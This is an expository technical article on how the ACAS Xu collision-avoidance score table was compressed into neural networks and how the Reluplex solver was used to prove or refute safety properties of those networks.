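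The safe regions also apply only to vertical advisories, so they could not be used to certify the turns in the ACAS Xu prototype. When researchers set out to compress that prototype's table into neural networks, they had no proof that the table was safe. Even a network that matched every score would have reproduced any unsafe advice in the table.

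## Replacing the ACAS Xu table with neural networks, 2016 to 2019

The score table of the ACAS Xu prototype was too large for certified aircraft computers. With FAA funding, researchers at Stanford University, APL and MIT Lincoln Laboratory looked for a smaller representation that would give nearly the same advisories. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed two, a folded version of the table and a neural network. The network used a thousandth of the table's memory and had fewer NMACs in simulation. Because it was slow, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) replaced it with 45 small networks. The journal version, published in 2019, has the same title and authors.

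### The memory limit

The prototype's 2.4-gigabyte table holds 600 million four-byte scores for 120 million states. To produce it, the developers first compute hundreds of gigabytes of scores with dynamic programming, then make the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly.

Modern computers can easily hold 2.4 gigabytes, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted the system to run on older equipment. That equipment has no formal memory limit, but Julian and colleagues considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough, which meant shrinking the table by a further factor of 20. Memory is still scarce on aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest versions of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 megabytes.

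Ordinary file compression does not solve the problem, because the computer would have to unpack the table before using it. With several intruders, the system may need scores from different parts of the table within the same second, so the whole table has to be in memory in a usable form.

ACAS X uses the scores of all the advisories in each state, not just the best advisory, because it averages scores over several possible positions of the intruder, combines the scores for different intruders and adds penalties computed during flight. A replacement for the table therefore has to reproduce the scores reasonably well and still rank the best advisory first.

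### Folding the table and growing trees

An earlier project had compressed the ACAS Xa table by storing repeated groups of scores only once. The project also found that each score could be stored in two bytes with no noticeable loss of performance. The ACAS Xu table is much larger and would still need 1.2 gigabytes with two-byte scores.

Julian and colleagues called their first method *origami* because it folds the table onto itself. It splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous advisory and new advisory. From each of these it separates out the lowest score across all values of tau, the time until vertical separation is lost. The remainders are often nearly the same in several tables, and if two differ by less than a chosen tolerance, the program keeps only one. It also checks for mirror images, since turning left in one encounter is equivalent to turning right in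 the reflected encounter.

A strict tolerance left 15 distinct tables and changed the best advisory in very few states. A looser one saved more memory but changed many more advisories, and even a single shared table did not fit into 120 megabytes:

| Method | Size in megabytes | States in which the best advisory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Origami, 15 distinct tables | 812.6 | 0.34% |
| Origami, 8 distinct tables | 492.6 | 0.36% |
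| Origami, 7 distinct tables | 446.9 | 5.98% |
| Origami, 1 distinct table | 172.7 | 11.61% |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 | Over 6% |
| Single neural network | 2.4 | 2.07% |

The sizes given for the origami method make it look more effective than it is. Each distinct table adds about 46 megabytes, roughly what its 24 million scores would take up at two bytes each. The fair comparison is therefore with the full table stored at two bytes per score, which would take up 1.2 gigabytes. The most faithful origami version is only about 30 per cent smaller than that.

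The decision trees come from the 2018 paper. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the distance is below some threshold. Each result leads to another test or to an endpoint, which stores the average scores of all the states that reach it. More tests make the tree more accurate but larger. Trees of up to 100 megabytes fitted the memory limit, but they changed the best advisory in more than 6 per cent of states, about three times as many as the network did.

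Julian and colleagues also tried linear regression, which multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds the results. Its typical error was 17.9, about as large as the spread of the scores, so it was hardly better than giving the average score for every state. They ruled out another common method, the support vector machine, because the computation it needs grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and the table has 120 million.

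### Training the first network

The first network takes all seven state variables and produces the five advisory scores. The researchers chose its layer sizes to give about 600,000 parameters (weights and constants). At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. The researchers tried three to seven hidden layers and chose six, since adding more brought little improvement.

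The researchers trained the network on the whole table. They made 1,200 passes through its 120 million states, each in a new random order, which took four days on a computer with four graphics processors. Most machine learning projects hold back some data to test the network on examples it has not seen. The researchers wanted the network to memorize a known table, so they could compare the two in every stored state. Christensen and colleagues follow the same practice and point out that overfitting, usually a fault, is welcome in this task. Comparing the network with the table does not test it at the points between stored states, where real encounters nearly always lie.

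Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A common loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. Networks trained with it gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because in many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores.

Suppose the system chooses the advisory with the highest score, and the table gives 10.0 to a strong left turn and 9.8 to COC. One network outputs 9.8 for the turn and 10.0 for COC, while another outputs 10.2 and 9.6. Both are wrong by 0.2 on each score, so they have the same squared error. But the first network chooses COC, while the second chooses the turn, as the table does.

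The researchers therefore used an *asymmetric* loss, which gives extra weight to errors that could change the advisory. These are scores that are too low for the best advisory or too high for any of the others. The extra weight is four times as large for the best advisory, to balance the one best advisory in each state against the four others. With weights of 8 and 2, for example, the first network's loss would be 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.40. The second network's errors are in the harmless direction, so its loss would remain 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

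The network kept only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories when trained with the plain squared error, and 90 to 94 per cent with the asymmetric loss. Even with the asymmetric loss, it gave a different output in 6 to 10 per cent of the states where the table advises a turn. Its overall error was about 2 per cent, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million states, so it must have been much more accurate where the table says COC.

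The network preserved the ranking of advisories less faithfully below first place. It changed the order of the two best advisories in 23.8 per cent of states, compared with 7.3 per cent for the most faithful origami table. These changes matter because online costs or the scores for a second intruder can make the second-best advisory the right choice. They would not matter if the system always followed the best score for a single, exactly known state.

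In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network did better than the table on all three measures. The probability of an NMAC was 1.272 in 10,000, compared with 1.546 for the table. The network gave an alert in 53.1 per cent of encounters instead of 55.5 per cent, and reversals were slightly rarer.

### From one network to 45

The network was about 50 times slower than the table in the 2018 tests. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system needs many evaluations every second because it has to handle up to 30 intruders, consider several possible positions for each, and look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. Thirty intruders with ten possible positions each would require 300 evaluations, or 0.18 seconds, not counting the evaluations needed to look ahead. Older aircraft computers would take much longer.

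Julian and colleagues first tried *pruning*, which removes the connections with the smallest weights and then retrains the rest. They removed 2 per cent of the connections at a time. Image recognition networks can lose 90 per cent of their connections without becoming noticeably worse, but this network's errors had doubled by the time it had lost 60 per cent. At 80 per cent, its advisories changed drastically. Pruning could not provide the needed 50-fold reduction in size without ruining the network.

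They then divided the table by tau and previous advisory. The table has nine values of tau and five possible previous advisories, which makes 45 pairs, and they trained a separate small network for each pair. Only five of the seven state variables remain as inputs. The other two determine which network the system uses:

| State variable | Range or values | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet | Network input |
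| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180 to 180 degrees | Network input |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | −180 to 180 degrees | Network input |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | Network input |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | Network input |
| Tau | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds | Selects the network |
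| Previous advisory | COC or one of four turns | Selects the network |

The ranges come from Bak and Tran (2022), *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The tau values are from Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*.

Each network in the 2018 paper has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. All 45 networks together have about as many parameters as the single large network, so they need about the same memory, but the system evaluates only one for each state. Producing an advisory took 3 per cent less time than with the table. Training was also faster, at about two hours per network, and four graphics processors could train all 45 in a day.

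Separate networks for different values of tau cannot learn how the scores change from one value to the next, as a single network can, because they do not share what they learn. The output may also jump when tau changes and a different network takes over. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) found that tau had less influence on the advisory than the other variables in the tables it studied, and suggests that tau may not be the best variable for dividing the networks.

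### Two repairs to the training

Before training the 45 networks, the developers changed the table. The old one often gave COC in the middle of an encounter and then alerted again, which Julian and colleagues call a *split* advisory. The developers revised the scores to make this less common and tested the new table and the networks on 10 million encounters.

The first set of small networks was less safe than the new table. Its NMAC probability was 1.846 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table, an increase of 25 per cent. Reversals were 76 per cent more common. Two changes to the training removed most of these differences:

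| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal | Probability of a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| Without the COC penalty | 1.564 | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.451 | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The first change concerned a penalty on COC that keeps the system from ending an advisory too early. The penalty applies when an advisory is active and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both continued straight. Suppose the intruder is 20,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to the left, flying in the opposite direction, and the aircraft close at 500 feet per second. They would pass 3,000 feet apart after 40 seconds, so the penalty applies. If the intruder were 4,100 feet to the left,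 the penalty would not apply.

This creates a sharp jump in the table's scores. Far from the intruder, the COC score is about 0 on one side of the boundary and −15 or lower on the other. The penalty does not spread to neighbouring states during dynamic programming, because once the system has given COC, the previous advisory is COC and the penalty no longer applies. Most other penalties do spread, which makes the scores change gradually.

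A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate a cliff with a steep slope. That uses up units it needs elsewhere, and the errors appeared throughout the range of positions, not only at the boundary. Julian and colleagues therefore subtracted the penalty from the training data and had the software calculate it in flight. If **r** is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and **v** its relative velocity, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that time are

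*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² and *d* = |**r** + *t***v**|.

The software adds the penalty to the network's COC score when *d* is below 4,000 feet. This reduced the NMAC probability from 1.846 to 1.564 in 10,000. Reversals fell only slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.0435.

The researchers traced the remaining reversals to the asymmetric loss. After a strong turn, one of the online costs lowers the scores of COC and weak turns so that the system doesn't end the strong turn too soon. Suppose the table gives 10.0 to COC and 9.5 to a strong left turn. An online cost of 1 reduces COC to 9.0, and the turn continues. The asymmetric loss tends to make a network exaggerate the difference, so it might output 10.4 and 9.2. After the same online cost, COC still scores higher, at 9.4 to 9.2, and the turn ends too early.

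To correct this, the researchers added the online costs to the table before choosing which advisory the loss should treat as best. In the example, that is now the strong left turn. The network still learns the original scores, but its errors tend to favour the turn. It might output 9.6 for COC and 9.9 for the turn, and the online cost then has the intended effect. This change lowered the NMAC probability to 1.451 and the reversal probability to 0.0314.

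The repair makes the networks depend on one set of online costs. ACAS X keeps these costs separate partly so that designers can adjust the system without computing a new table. If they changed the costs substantially, they might have to retrain the networks.

### Whether the networks outperform the table

Both papers report that a network can outperform the table it was trained on. This is possible because the two handle positions between grid points differently. The prototype's horizontal logic uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its advisory can change abruptly when an aircraft crosses into a new cell. The earlier vertical prototype averaged the scores of the surrounding points. A network takes the exact position as input and produces a smooth transition.

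In an encounter from the 2016 paper, the table and the network both advise a left turn, but the network does so earlier. With the table, the ownship cannot get past the intruder in time. The system reverses the turn to pass behind it, but too late to prevent an NMAC. With the network, the ownship passes safely in front. The 2018 paper shows one encounter in which the network alerts seven seconds before the table, and another in which it turns the opposite way and avoids an NMAC. These are examples of how a network can do better than the table, and they don't measure how often it does worse.

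The smoothness may have little to do with using neural networks. The researchers compared the networks with a table that kept only one in 180 of its original entries and did not interpolate between them. Averaging the scores of neighbouring grid points might have brought some of the same benefit, but neither paper tests this.

A copy can also seem safer simply because it alerts more often. The origami version with seven distinct tables changed the best advisory in 6 per cent of states, yet it reduced the NMAC probability from 1.546 to 1.296 in 10,000, almost as much as the network did. It alerted in 65 per cent of encounters instead of 55 per cent. Fewer NMACs are therefore not evidence of a better copy. The single network's result is more impressive because it also alerted less often.

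The network's lower alert rate may not carry over to ordinary flying. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that their encounters concentrate on near misses and that alerting earlier often means more unnecessary alerts. They call for further tests of whether the network would still alert less in a broader range of encounters. More than half of the encounters in their sample lead to an alert, so the sample offers few chances to see how often a system disturbs aircraft that would have passed far apart.

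The 45 networks' results are much closer to the table's. Their NMAC probability is 1.4 per cent lower than the table's, whereas the single network's was 18 per cent lower than the old table's. If every encounter counted equally, the new figures would correspond to 1,451 NMACs for the networks and 1,472 for the table in 10 million encounters. A difference of 21 could easily be due to chance, unless the two systems failed in almost exactly the same encounters. In the 2016 simulations, encounters had different weights, which makes the uncertainty harder to judge. Neither paper gives margins of error.

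On the other measures, the final networks gave 3 per cent fewer alerts and 17 per cent fewer split advisories than the new table, but 16 per cent more reversals. Julian and colleagues call this increase slight, but it matters to a remote pilot because a reversal means undoing a turn that has already begun.

The two papers' figures cannot be combined. The NMAC probabilities of 1.272 for the single network and 1.451 for the 45 networks come from different tables and sets of encounters, so the higher figure is not evidence that dividing the network made it less safe. The earlier 18 per cent improvement does not apply to the 45 networks either. The researchers developed their repairs in response to simulation results and do not report a final test on new encounters.

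The 2018 paper concludes that the networks can replace the table without loss of performance. That describes the average results on these encounters better than "outperforms" does. But good average results don't rule out serious failures, and Bak and Tran later found collisions in the compressed system even under ideal conditions.

Julian and colleagues also simulated ten aircraft that each used the networks and combined the scores for the other nine. During the 80-second flight, no two aircraft came closer than 5,564 feet, though several reversed their turns. The simulation is a useful demonstration that the scores work with more than one intruder, but a single scenario with random starting positions does not measure safety.

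### The released networks

The 45 networks that other researchers use have 50 units in each hidden layer, instead of the 45 units used in the 2018 paper. Each network therefore has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 networks together have 598,725, which take up about 2.4 megabytes. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the size as 5 megabytes, which was the size of the original single network when saved as a text file.

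It is unclear whether the released networks include the two repairs, because researchers were already analysing those networks in 2017 and the 2018 paper does not link its simulation results to the released files. The NMAC probability of 1.451 in 10,000 is for the paper's final networks and may not hold for the released ones.

The publications also differ on how to read the scores. In the 2018 paper, the advisory with the highest score is best. The 2016 paper's equations pick the highest score, but its text describes the scores as costs and the lowest as the best. For the released networks, the lowest score is best, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) both state. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), however, describes the system as choosing the highest.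 Anyone who runs the files and reads the scores the wrong way round will select the worst advisory in every state.

The training data are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the released networks match their table. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective* therefore measures the accuracy of modified networks against the outputs of the original ones, which means that any mistakes the originals made in copying the table count as correct answers.

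Boniol and colleagues compared five of the released networks with a set of ACAS Xu tables, which they describe as the certified ones. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the tables' advisory was clear of conflict (COC), but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning the complicated boundaries between turn advisories.

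However, the networks evidently learned from different tables, with nine values of tau instead of ten and about 120 million states in total instead of 450 million. Some of the disagreement therefore probably reflects changes the developers made to the logic rather than compression errors. The comparison still shows that the released networks would be a poor substitute for the newer tables.

Boniol and colleagues also offer an exact way to compress these tables. A *binary decision diagram* finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and it stores identical parts only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many parts are identical. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, without changing the advisory in any stored state. All five diagrams together would fit easily within the 120-megabyte target.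 On one small embedded computer, a diagram took 7.4 microseconds on average to find an advisory, compared with 514 for a network.

The diagrams do this by storing only the best advisory, without the scores. This works for one intruder in a known position, but ACAS X needs the scores to handle several intruders or average over uncertain positions. The networks keep approximate scores for those purposes, but they sometimes give a different advisory from the table.

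Because a network accepts any position and speed within its range, simulation cannot test every input. Julian and colleagues noted that neural networks had no precedent in certified safety-critical avionics. They suggested Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about ReLU networks, as a possible way to verify the networks.

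## Reluplex: the first proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex is an algorithm that either proves a statement about a ReLU network or finds an input that violates it. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. Earlier tools for this purpose had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. All five authors worked at Stanford University, and two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also helped develop the ACAS Xu networks.

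### Why testing is not enough

A computer can check every entry in a score table, but a network's bad outputs may lie between the inputs that engineers test. For example, this function is a ReLU network with one input and three hidden units:

*f*(*x*) = 1000 × [max(0, *x* − 0.50) − 2 max(0, *x* − 0.51) + max(0, *x* − 0.52)]

Its output is 0 everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, where it rises to 10 and falls back. Someone who tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 will get 0 every time. A finer grid would reveal this spike but could miss a narrower one.

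Katz and colleagues point out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that a continuous network has no faults. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs would take 10 billion evaluations and still leave gaps of about 600 feet between one tested distance and the next.

### Turning a property into a question

Suppose engineers want to prove that a network never outputs COC when an intruder is close and directly ahead. They ask the opposite question: is there an input of this kind for which COC has the best score? The program receives three sets of constraints:

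- the ranges of the five inputs
- the equations of the network
- the negated output condition, in this case that the COC score is no higher than any of the other four (in these networks the lowest score is best)

If some set of values meets all the constraints, the problem is *satisfiable*, and those values are a counterexample to the property. If no such values exist, the problem is *unsatisfiable*, which proves that the property holds for every input in the given ranges, including those between test points.

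Some properties require more work. The statement "the network advises a strong right turn" is false if any of the other four outputs has a better score, so the program has to rule out four possibilities. ("Strong" turns are at 3 degrees per second and "weak" ones at 1.5.)

All the constraints are linear except the ReLUs. A ReLU unit is *active* when it passes on a positive value and *inactive* when it outputs zero. A linear equation describes the unit in either state, so if the state of every unit were known, linear programming could answer the question quickly. But 300 units with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cannot occur for any input, but checking them all one by one would take far too long.

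### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve all the others quickly.

The argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A or B or C" becomes

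1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the results. With 20 conditions, it can reach 20 only if all of them hold at once. A program that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 20 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs extra units to exclude these. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the units in the original proof did not do this and replaced them with units that compute |*x* − ½| − ½, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. They also found a gap in the argument that solutions are quick to check, because an input might need too many digits to write down. Their version checks a list of active and inactive units instead. The original conclusion was correct,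 and they extended it to networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

The translation needs one input per variable, but the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) stores all the variables as base-4 digits of a single input and proves that a version of the problem restricted to inputs of that form is hard. A problem with few inputs can therefore still be hard. But NP-completeness describes how the difficulty can grow in the worst case, and a particular network with 300 units may still be manageable.

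### Reluplex on a network with two hidden units

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a tiny network that has an input *x*, two hidden units and an output *y*. One hidden unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and *y* is the sum of their outputs, so the network computes the absolute value of *x*. They use the algorithm to check whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The answer is obviously yes, which makes the steps easy to follow.

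Reluplex represents each hidden unit by a pair of variables: *b* is its value before the cut-off at zero, and *f* is its value after. The network then consists of three linear equations,

*b*₁ = *x*, *b*₂ = −*x* and *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂,

and two ReLU constraints,

*f*₁ = max(0, *b*₁) and *f*₂ = max(0, *b*₂).

The simplex method starts with a guess and repairs one violation at a time. For each equation, it adds a variable that measures the mismatch between the two sides. For example, *a*₃ = *y* − *f*₁ − *f*₂ must end up as 0. At any moment, some variables are free to change, and the algorithm calculates the others from them. An *update* changes a free variable. A *pivot* rearranges an equation so that a free variable and a calculated one swap roles.

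Reluplex adds rules for the ReLUs. It lets *b* and *f* disagree for a while, then repairs the pair by changing one of them. In the example, all variables start at 0:

| Step | *x* | *b*₁ | *f*₁ | *b*₂ | *f*₂ | *y* | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *y* is below 0.5 |
| Update *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *y* is not *f*₁ + *f*₂ |
| Pivot, then correct *f*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *f*₁ is not max(0, *b*₁) |
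| Update *b*₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *b*₁ is not *x* |
| Pivot, then correct *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *b*₂ is not −*x* |
| Pivot, then correct *b*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

In the third row, for instance, the mismatch *a*₃ is 0.5. The pivot rearranges the equation for *a*₃ into *f*₁ = *y* − *f*₂ − *a*₃, which makes *a*₃ free. Setting it to 0 raises *f*₁ to 0.5. That breaks the ReLU constraint, and the next step repairs it.

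The algorithm stops with a valid solution, an input of 0.5 and an output of 0.5. It never has to choose whether a unit is active and explore the consequences.

### Tightening bounds and splitting cases

Repairs alone can't prove that no solution exists. Suppose the question is whether the same network can output 1.5 or more for an input *x* between 0 and 1. For these inputs, *b*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *b*₂ between −1 and 0. The second unit therefore always outputs 0, and *y* is at most 1. Since this is below the required 1.5, the problem is unsatisfiable. Reluplex derives such bounds throughout the search, and they often determine a ReLU's state, so Reluplex doesn't have to guess it.

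If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, these bounds are too loose. Each hidden unit can output up to 1, so the bounds allow *y* to reach 2. Reluplex can *split* the problem on one unit. If the first unit is active, *x* is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and *y* is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, it outputs 0 and *y* again cannot exceed 1. Neither case allows a counterexample, which completes the proof. One split was enough because fixing the state of one unit also fixed the state of the other.

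Reluplex split on a ReLU only after trying to repair it five times. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough, because tighter bounds then settled the rest. When the program reached a contradiction, it traced the cause and could undo several splits at once. For property 1, the first of the ten properties tested, it made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks for which it found a proof, or roughly 37,000 per network, which is negligible compared with 2³⁰⁰.

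Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with four hours allowed for each question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, answered three. Of the four general-purpose logic solvers, two answered two questions each and the other two answered none. All eight questions had a solution, so the comparison did not test how well the programs prove that no solution exists, which usually takes longer.

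### The ten properties

Most of the ten properties describe a region of encounters and what a network should or should not output there. The researchers wanted to show that the networks do not advise unnecessary turns, that they give consistent advisories within a region, and that they do not advise strong turns when vertical separation will last for a long time. These are the input ranges for six of the properties, converted to degrees and knots:

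| | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 5 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in feet | At least 55,948 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder | Any | Within 3.4° of straight ahead | Within 3.4° of straight ahead | 11° to 23° to the left | 135° to 180° to the right |
| Intruder's heading | Any | Within 2.4° of opposite | Exactly the same as the ownship's | Within 0.3° of opposite | Within 5.7° of the ownship's |
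| Ownship speed in knots | At least 678 | At least 581 | At least 592 | 59 to 237 | 355 to 711 |
| Intruder speed in knots | At most 36 | At least 569 | 415 to 474 | 0 to 237 | 355 to 711 |

Properties 3 and 4 apply to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are the networks for a previous advisory of COC and a tau of 60 seconds or more, presumably left out because COC can be reasonable when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for that long. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network.

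The results were mixed:

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC score of at most 1,500 for a distant, much slower intruder | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | COC never the worst-scoring output in the same situations | 36 | Violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23.0 |
| 3 | No COC for an intruder close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 |
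| 4 | No COC for a slower intruder close ahead | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 |
| 5 | Strong right turn for a near intruder on the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | COC for an intruder at least 12,000 feet away and well to one side | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | No strong turn when tau is 100 seconds | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8 | COC or a continued weak left turn when tau is 100 seconds | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
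| 9 | Strong left turn for a nearby intruder, even after a weak right turn | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | COC for an intruder at least 36,000 feet away on the left | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The program made 171 checks in total, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a reported counterexample and five in a timeout. A proof of property 1 took about 2.7 hours per network on average. The times do not include runs that timed out.

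Property 7 was hard mainly because it covers a network's whole input range, so Reluplex can determine the states of fewer units in advance. The proofs that succeeded cover much smaller regions. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input range by volume. Property 4 covers a region with zero volume, because it fixes the intruder's heading at exactly the ownship's, and a difference of a tenth of a degree would fall outside the proof. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since few places matter more than the space just in front of the aircraft, but it indicates how much the properties leave unchecked.

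The properties can also be weaker than they first appear. Property 1 limits the COC score to 1,500 but does not require COC to have the best score, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn. Properties 1 and 2 also assume a drone flying at 678 knots or more, slightly above the speed of sound at sea level, and an intruder flying at about 36 knots or less.

### Two violations, two verdicts

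Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right of the ownship, flying in nearly the same direction. The previous advisory was a weak left turn, and vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. The network should continue the weak turn or output COC. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and the output also disagreed with the score table. The developers had already noticed the discrepancy in simulations, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would correct it.

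Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but the paper reports that this was acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, and property 2 applies only when that advisory was a turn. A network may therefore favor continuing the turn even though the intruder is far away.

That explanation is incomplete, because a preference for the previous advisory explains only why one turn scores better than COC, and property 2 fails only if COC scores worst of all five outputs. After a weak left turn, for example, even a strong right turn would have to score at least as well as COC. The reason might be the penalty for ending an advisory too early, which the developers built into the score table. It worsens COC's score without affecting the turns. The paper does not examine this possibility or report whether the table also violates the property.

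It is sometimes right to excuse a violation, because a counterexample can reveal that engineers wrote a property that is stricter than what they want. But if they judge a property only after seeing the result, a violation no longer has a definite meaning. It would be safer to correct the property, explain the change and check the new version. For property 2, the new version could require that COC or the previous advisory always has the best score. The paper does not report such a check.

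### Robustness to small changes

The researchers also tested the networks for *local robustness*. A network is δ-locally robust at a point **x** if its advisory stays the same when any or all of the input values in **x** change by at most δ each.

Katz and colleagues checked the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary input points. At one point, Reluplex took about four hours to prove robustness for δ = 0.1. At another, it found a change of advisory for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds, then took ten minutes to prove that none exists for δ = 0.025. If δ applies to inputs scaled so that each full range equals 1, as is common in training, then 0.025 corresponds to about 1,500 feet of distance and 9 degrees of direction.

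The table itself has boundaries where even a tiny change to the input can change the best advisory, so a change of advisory is not always a fault. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed limiting how much the scores may change. They tested five points, for inputs within δ = 0.018 of each, with limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. All five met the loosest limit, but only three met the strictest. The slowest proof took 10.6 hours on one computer and 2.5 hours when divided among five.

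These results cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen points. To check a whole region at once, Reluplex has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. At the time, it could do this only for networks with a few dozen units.

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) tried to choose more meaningful regions. They took about 2.7 million inputs with known advisories for one ACAS Xu network and grouped neighbouring inputs that had the same advisory. They used Reluplex to check whether the advisory stayed the same throughout each of the 40 densest groups, allowing up to 12 hours per group. Reluplex proved this for 18 groups and found counterexamples in six. For nine more it ruled out some of the wrong advisories before time ran out, and for three it reached no result. The paper does not account for the remaining four.

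Each of the 18 proofs covers only part of its group's region. The researchers formed the groups using straight-line distance, which gives round regions, but Reluplex cannot handle that measure. They instead used the sum of the absolute differences in each input, which restricts each check to a diamond-shaped core. In five dimensions, this core has only about 5 per cent of the round region's volume.

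The developers of the networks then helped decide which counterexamples were realistic. They required the speeds and the intruder's heading to match those of nearby inputs that the network had classified correctly. Counterexamples remained in four of the six groups. In some of these counterexamples, the network chose a strong left turn where a strong right turn was correct. ACAS Xu specialists confirmed that these were errors but considered them borderline or short-range cases of little interest. They may have been right, since the two turns can have nearly equal scores near a boundary. Confirming this would require simulating what happens after the wrong turn.

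### How far to trust "unsatisfiable"

In exact arithmetic, Reluplex is *sound*, meaning its answers are always correct, and *complete*, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. But the program that produced the results used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower and a single proof can take millions of pivots.

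In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, because the 1 is lost to rounding. To limit such errors, the researchers' program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots. If the error exceeded one millionth, the program recalculated its equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed at most two recalculations. Katz and colleagues state that this precaution increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

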